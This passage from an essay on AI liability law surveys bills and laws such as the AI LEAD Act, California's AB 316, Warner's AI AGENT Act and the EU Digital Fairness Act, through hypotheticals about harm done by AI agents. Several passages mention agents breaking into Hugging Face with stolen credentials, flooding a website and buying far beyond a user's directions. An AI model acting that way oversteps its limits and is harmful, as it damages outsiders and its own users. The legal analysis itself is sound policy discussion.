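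However, the wholesaler may not be able to sue under the bill. The bill's headings refer to "harm to business or consumer", and it defines a person to include a company, but the section that creates the right to sue lists only individuals, classes of individuals, and federal and state attorneys general. In 2012 the Supreme Court read "individual" in another statute to mean a human being. On that reading the wholesaler could not sue because it is a company, though a self-employed plumber could. The wholesaler might still use the bill's ban on unreasonable caps in a suit under state law, because the ban also covers liability under "applicable State law". The omission of companies looks like a drafting slip that a committee would fix if it took up the bill.

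The bill is also lenient toward deployers, the firms that run someone else's system. It would make them liable only if they substantially modified or intentionally misused the system, or if the developer could not pay. Ordinary carelessness, such as failing to limit how fast an agent sends requests, would not make them liable under the bill. The small manufacturer whose website crashed would have to sue the deployer under state law, which the bill mostly leaves alone.

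The Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group, endorsed the bill. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025), written by defence lawyers, objected that the bill's findings appear to rest on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet decided liability. The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and no vote on it is known. It will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

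### Broad bills and narrow ones

Other broad proposals have got no further. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, that would impose a duty of care on both developers and deployers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written a model state bill that would settle whether product liability covers AI models. The institute objects that developers use contracts with other businesses to shift responsibility onto smaller firms that cannot test or fix the model, which fairly describes the standard terms the wholesaler accepted. A companion bill would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm.

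Narrower measures have done better, most clearly in California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. In October 2025 he signed a law that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and lets injured users sue. According to Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk*, legislators in other states have been working on similar rules about chatbots and children.

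The same split appears in Europe. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped any victim, including a company, to prove that somebody's fault had caused an AI system's output to do harm. Courts could have ordered the operator of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, and in some cases would have presumed the causal link. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, objected, while technology companies had argued that the new product liability law was enough. That law, Directive 2024/2853, was adopted, but it allows only individuals to claim.

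The prediction has held, but it was easy to get right, because only a few per cent of the bills introduced in Congress become law, whatever their subject. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The stalled AI LEAD Act is therefore weak evidence about software codes in particular. The comparisons within one legislature are better evidence, because one governor and one Commission each faced both a broad measure and a narrow one. But those measures also differed in ways other than breadth.

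### Who answers for the agent

California's AB 316 is the clearest American example of a rule about responsibility that passed before any rule about quality. Written by Assemblymember Maggy Krell, a Democrat, it took effect on January 1, 2026. There is no known organised campaign against it on the scale of the fight over UCITA. The law covers anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system. If the small manufacturer sued in California, the deployer could not argue in its defence that the agent acted on its own when it flooded the website with requests. The manufacturer would still have to prove that the deployer was careless.

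The law was easy to pass partly because it takes little away from defendants. American courts had shown no sign of accepting that a program, which has no legal capacity or money, should bear the blame instead of its owner. By settling the question, the law does save the parties the cost of litigating it.

PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes a federal injunction of March 2026 that stopped Perplexity's shopping agent from logging in to customers' Amazon accounts. The customers had given permission, but Amazon had not. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set the injunction aside about five months later. The judges held, on the evidence they had, that when a customer tells an agent to shop on Amazon, the federal anti-hacking statute treats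 the customer as the one gaining access. UETA likewise treats the customer as the one placing the agent's orders. This approach helps a user who wants an agent to shop freely, but it may hurt the same user when the agent causes damage.

A United Nations commission adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which any country may enact. It attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. It also offers a rule that the other side cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. UETA left out a defence of this kind in 1999. For the wholesaler whose agent ordered 1,000 valves instead of 10, the result would again depend on whether the distributor could tell that the order was unexpected.

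### Senator Warner's bill

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, has tried to deal with responsibility and quality together in his AI AGENT Act. He released a draft on June 29, 2026, and introduced it as S. 5051 on the day OpenAI reported its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) describes a bill that would let people appoint an AI agent to deal with any online platform that has at least 50 million American customers, and would require the platform to let the agent in on fair terms. The agent's provider would register with the Federal Trade Commission, keep records of what the agent did, and show them to the user. The provider could not run the agent for its own benefit at the user's expense, or in a way "inconsistent with the user's directions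 or expectations". FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* adds that no contract could waive the provider's main duties.

Taken literally, the rule on directions is a strict promise of quality. If a user tells an agent to buy 10 of something and it buys 1,000, the agent has acted against the user's directions, however carefully the provider built it. But the penalties DLA Piper lists are removal from the register and enforcement by the commission, so the user might get a record of the mistake but no money. The wholesaler would gain even less, because the draft refers to individuals and a valve distributor has fewer than 50 million customers.

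Providers would also have to know what loyalty requires in each case. Tech Policy Press lists some prerequisites that it concludes are not yet in place, including ways for agents to understand a particular consumer's interests and for consumers to understand what their agents do. The bill has not passed. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported on October 1 that a Republican's objection had blocked an AI safety bill Warner was trying to advance.

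A smaller House bill deals only with identity. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, want federal standards that would let a company tell whose agent is on its network, as Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but federal contractors would be under pressure to follow them. Knowing whose agent crashed its website would be valuable to the small manufacturer, which otherwise might not know whom to sue.

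### A company run by an AI agent

Delaware officials have suggested giving an AI agent its own legal identity. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes an "Artificial Intelligence Company", a new kind of company whose daily business an AI agent could run under close supervision. Norm Ai, a company that sells legal AI, is developing the idea with Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez. She and Norm Ai's founder, John Nay, argue that agents already negotiate contracts and pay suppliers, so bringing them under company law would be better than trying to stop them. The idea was still a proposal in late July 2026 and is not known to have been enacted.

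Under UETA the wholesaler owes the distributor $40,000 for the 1,000 valves its agent ordered. If the wholesaler had moved its purchasing into such a company and the agent had ordered the valves in the company's name, only the company would owe the money, assuming the ordinary rule of limited liability applied. If the company had $5,000 in the bank, the distributor could lose up to $35,000. Legislators could prevent this by requiring the company to hold enough capital or insurance. Without such a rule, suppliers would have good reason to object, or to refuse to deal with these companies.

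Delaware earns a large share of its revenue from registering companies, so it stands to gain from being first. Virginia's legislators had similar hopes when supporters told them UCITA would attract high-tech jobs.

### The Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would apply directly in every member state. According to a Legal 500 article by lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, Article 26 covers software that makes contracts for consumers. A consumer using such an agent for the first time would choose whether to confirm every purchase, some, or none.

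Suppose the record collector in Lyon lets his agent buy anything up to €50 without asking. The agent would have to ask him before buying a €200 album. If a record shop pays the agent's provider for recommendations, the agent would have to disclose the payment and ask him before buying even a €20 album, whatever setting he had chosen. This addresses the danger that a developer builds an agent to favor one shop. The lawyers call the rule a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification".

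The proposal's preamble adds that using an agent does not waive a consumer's rights, which include returning most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. If the agent buys the wrong record, the collector can usually send it back, which is simpler than proving that the agent was defective. The wholesaler has no such right on either side of the Atlantic.

The Parliament and the Council have not yet agreed on a text, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the act entered into force. Their last consumer law on software took more than three years to pass. It is too early to say who will oppose this one hardest, but companies that depend on commissions from shops have the most to lose.

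In Europe, quality rules came first. The 2019 directive has applied to paid AI services since January 2022, while the EU is only now writing rules on how agents make contracts. British consumers have had quality rights in digital content since 2015, but Britain has no statute on automated contracts. The prediction that rules on who is bound by a contract come first seems to hold for the United States, where sellers resist mandatory quality rules, but not for software legislation in general.

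### Carve-outs and disclosure

Industries rarely ask for an exemption from a bill that is unlikely to pass. The studios and publishers got their exemptions when the Virginia legislature was about to act, so the lack of exemptions in the AI LEAD Act proves little. AB 316 passed without exemptions, but it requires very little of a careful business.

The Digital Fairness Act proposal does contain an exemption, since Article 26 does not cover financial services. Banks are well organised, but they also have their own consumer rules, and nobody has shown that lobbying produced the exclusion. In the United States, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, proposed in 2025 to exempt AI developers themselves from liability when licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems. PYMNTS reports that a developer would qualify only by publishing its main design specifications and a model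 card, which summarises how a system performs and where it fails.

Lummis's bill resembles the ALI reporters' idea that "disclosure is the disclaimer", but it is more generous to sellers. Section 3.05(b) protected a seller that warned of a known defect from liability for that defect, while the Lummis bill could protect a developer that published its documents even against claims about faults the documents never mentioned.

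None of these measures would copy section 3.05(b), so the prediction that developers would join forces against it remains untested. The AI LEAD Act's rule on warnings comes closest. It would make a developer liable for failing to warn of a risk that it knew of or reasonably should have foreseen. That goes further than the ALI's section, which Radcliffe attacked for fear that customers would argue for this kind of liability. The bill's definition of a developer would include a volunteer who gives away a system for others to use. If the bill came to a vote, open and proprietary developers would have the same reason to fight it as they had to fight the ALI's section in 2009.

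The nearest evidence from recent years is mixed. OpenAI and Google, which keep their leading models closed, and Meta, which had released its models openly, all opposed SB 1047, but that bill imposed a duty of care. A year later California passed a bill, endorsed by Anthropic, that required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. But a developer loses less by reporting an incident to an official than by telling 10,000 customers that its agent misreads pack sizes.

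### Overriding state law

In 1999 the ULC had to persuade each state legislature to adopt its rules, and Iowa and three other states passed laws to keep those rules out. Several recent federal proposals would take the choice away from the states.

A provision in the 2025 budget bill would have barred states for ten years from placing "legal impediments" on AI, including some liability rules. Forty state attorneys general opposed it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

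On June 4, 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. It would require audits and incident reports from large developers and, for three years, stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Trahan had already drawn significant criticism over the limit on state laws, according to Roll Call (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would combine a similar limit with a federal duty of care. Neither draft has become law.

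The three-year ban would probably leave most of the wholesaler's rights alone, because contract law and negligence apply to everyone, not just AI developers. It would be much more likely to block a state version of the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill. The ban would therefore make it harder for states to write new rules for agents, but judges could still develop the old ones, as they did for software after 1999. The AI LEAD Act would instead set a federal minimum and let states go further.

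### Courts, regulators and insurers

The Trump administration has come close to making the last prediction official policy. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability law will work better than new rules. On October 9 the White House's AI task force warned companies to report incidents with their models at once and repair any harm.

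Existing law does not make creators liable for everything they build, because it lets them limit what they owe customers. The wholesaler with the unwanted pipe fittings would still be arguing over $2,400. The law may also fail to protect people who aren't customers. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it "remains unsettled" whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share the responsibility.

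Plaintiffs have sued despite that uncertainty. California's attorney general and a non-profit are suing OpenAI over the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere, and Florida's attorney general has sued the company on a product liability theory. Judges have let claims against Workday and Character.AI go ahead. Insurers have added AI exclusions to some policies and started selling AI cover in others.

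The ALI is also trying again to shape the law through the courts. In 2024 it began work on Principles on civil liability for artificial intelligence, with Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, as reporter. No approved text is known. The ULC, which took software rules to state legislatures in 1999, has no known act on liability for AI.

This prediction also deserves somewhat less weight because lawsuits follow injuries within months and statutes take years, so courts would probably have come first even if UCITA had passed everywhere. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that judges should extend negligence law step by step, so relying on courts is not necessarily a sign that legislation has failed. One of his suggestions is to allow claims for purely economic loss when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. That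 might help Hugging Face, whose intruders used stolen credentials, more than the manufacturer, whose website only received too many requests.

### Reasons the record may mislead

The sample has only three attempts: UCITA, the 2003 amendments to Article 2, and the 2023 plan. If each had started with an even chance of success, all three would still have failed one time in eight. The attempts were also not independent, because the same dispute between software publishers and their customers damaged the first two.

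People also study these proposals because they failed, and they can find reasons for any failure. Article 2 is a broad quality code that protects business buyers, and every state but Louisiana enacted it. Congress passed a consumer warranty law in 1975. A study of all American commercial legislation would give less reason to expect a broad code to fail. The best reply is that Article 2's warranties were easy to disclaim, so sellers had little reason to fight them. This suggests a narrower prediction, that the United States will not enact quality rules that protect business buyers and that contracts cannot override. Nothing from 2025 or 2026 contradicts that prediction.

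AI is also more politically prominent than software warranties ever were. Few voters had heard of UCITA, but a Treasury secretary has discussed AI liability before Congress, and senators from both parties have written bills about it. Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026 and are preparing bills on testing, consumer protection and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which cites Reuters.

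That may be enough to change the outcome, but a president who prefers existing law can veto a bill until January 2029. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's support for new rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Public attention has also concentrated on chatbots that harm children and agents that break into computers, so a commercial loss such as a wholesaler's 1,485 surplus pipe fittings is unlikely to come up at a Senate hearing.

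The strongest reason for doubt is that AI agents harm people who signed nothing. UCITA's opponents were mostly customers, and the sellers could answer that customers had agreed to the terms. Hugging Face had agreed to no such terms. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes for a human being, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

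Two proposals from October 2026 address that gap. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' ability to hack. It would also apply to operators of agents and add criminal penalties (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). An agent that crashes a website by sending it too many requests is not hacking in the usual sense, so the manufacturer would probably recover nothing under this bill.

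Trahan's draft is wider. She released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, on October 7, and Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. In the earlier example, two website crashes a year were too expensive to prevent, and the website owners bore the $80,000 loss. Under a rule like Trahan's, the developer would pay if the final text counts lost sales as harm. The draft has no publicly known Republican backing, and the White House's preference for existing law weighs against it, but a new House majority could take it up in January.

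American law has changed quickly to protect injured outsiders before, without a code. California's highest court adopted strict liability for defective products in 1963. The ALI put a similar rule into its Restatement of tort law two years later, and most states' courts accepted it within little more than a decade. The ALI had far less success with software contracts in 2009, and the product liability rule is the most hopeful precedent for its new project on AI. However, those cases involved people hurt by cars and power tools, and the economic loss rule still limited most disappointed business buyers to claims under their contracts.
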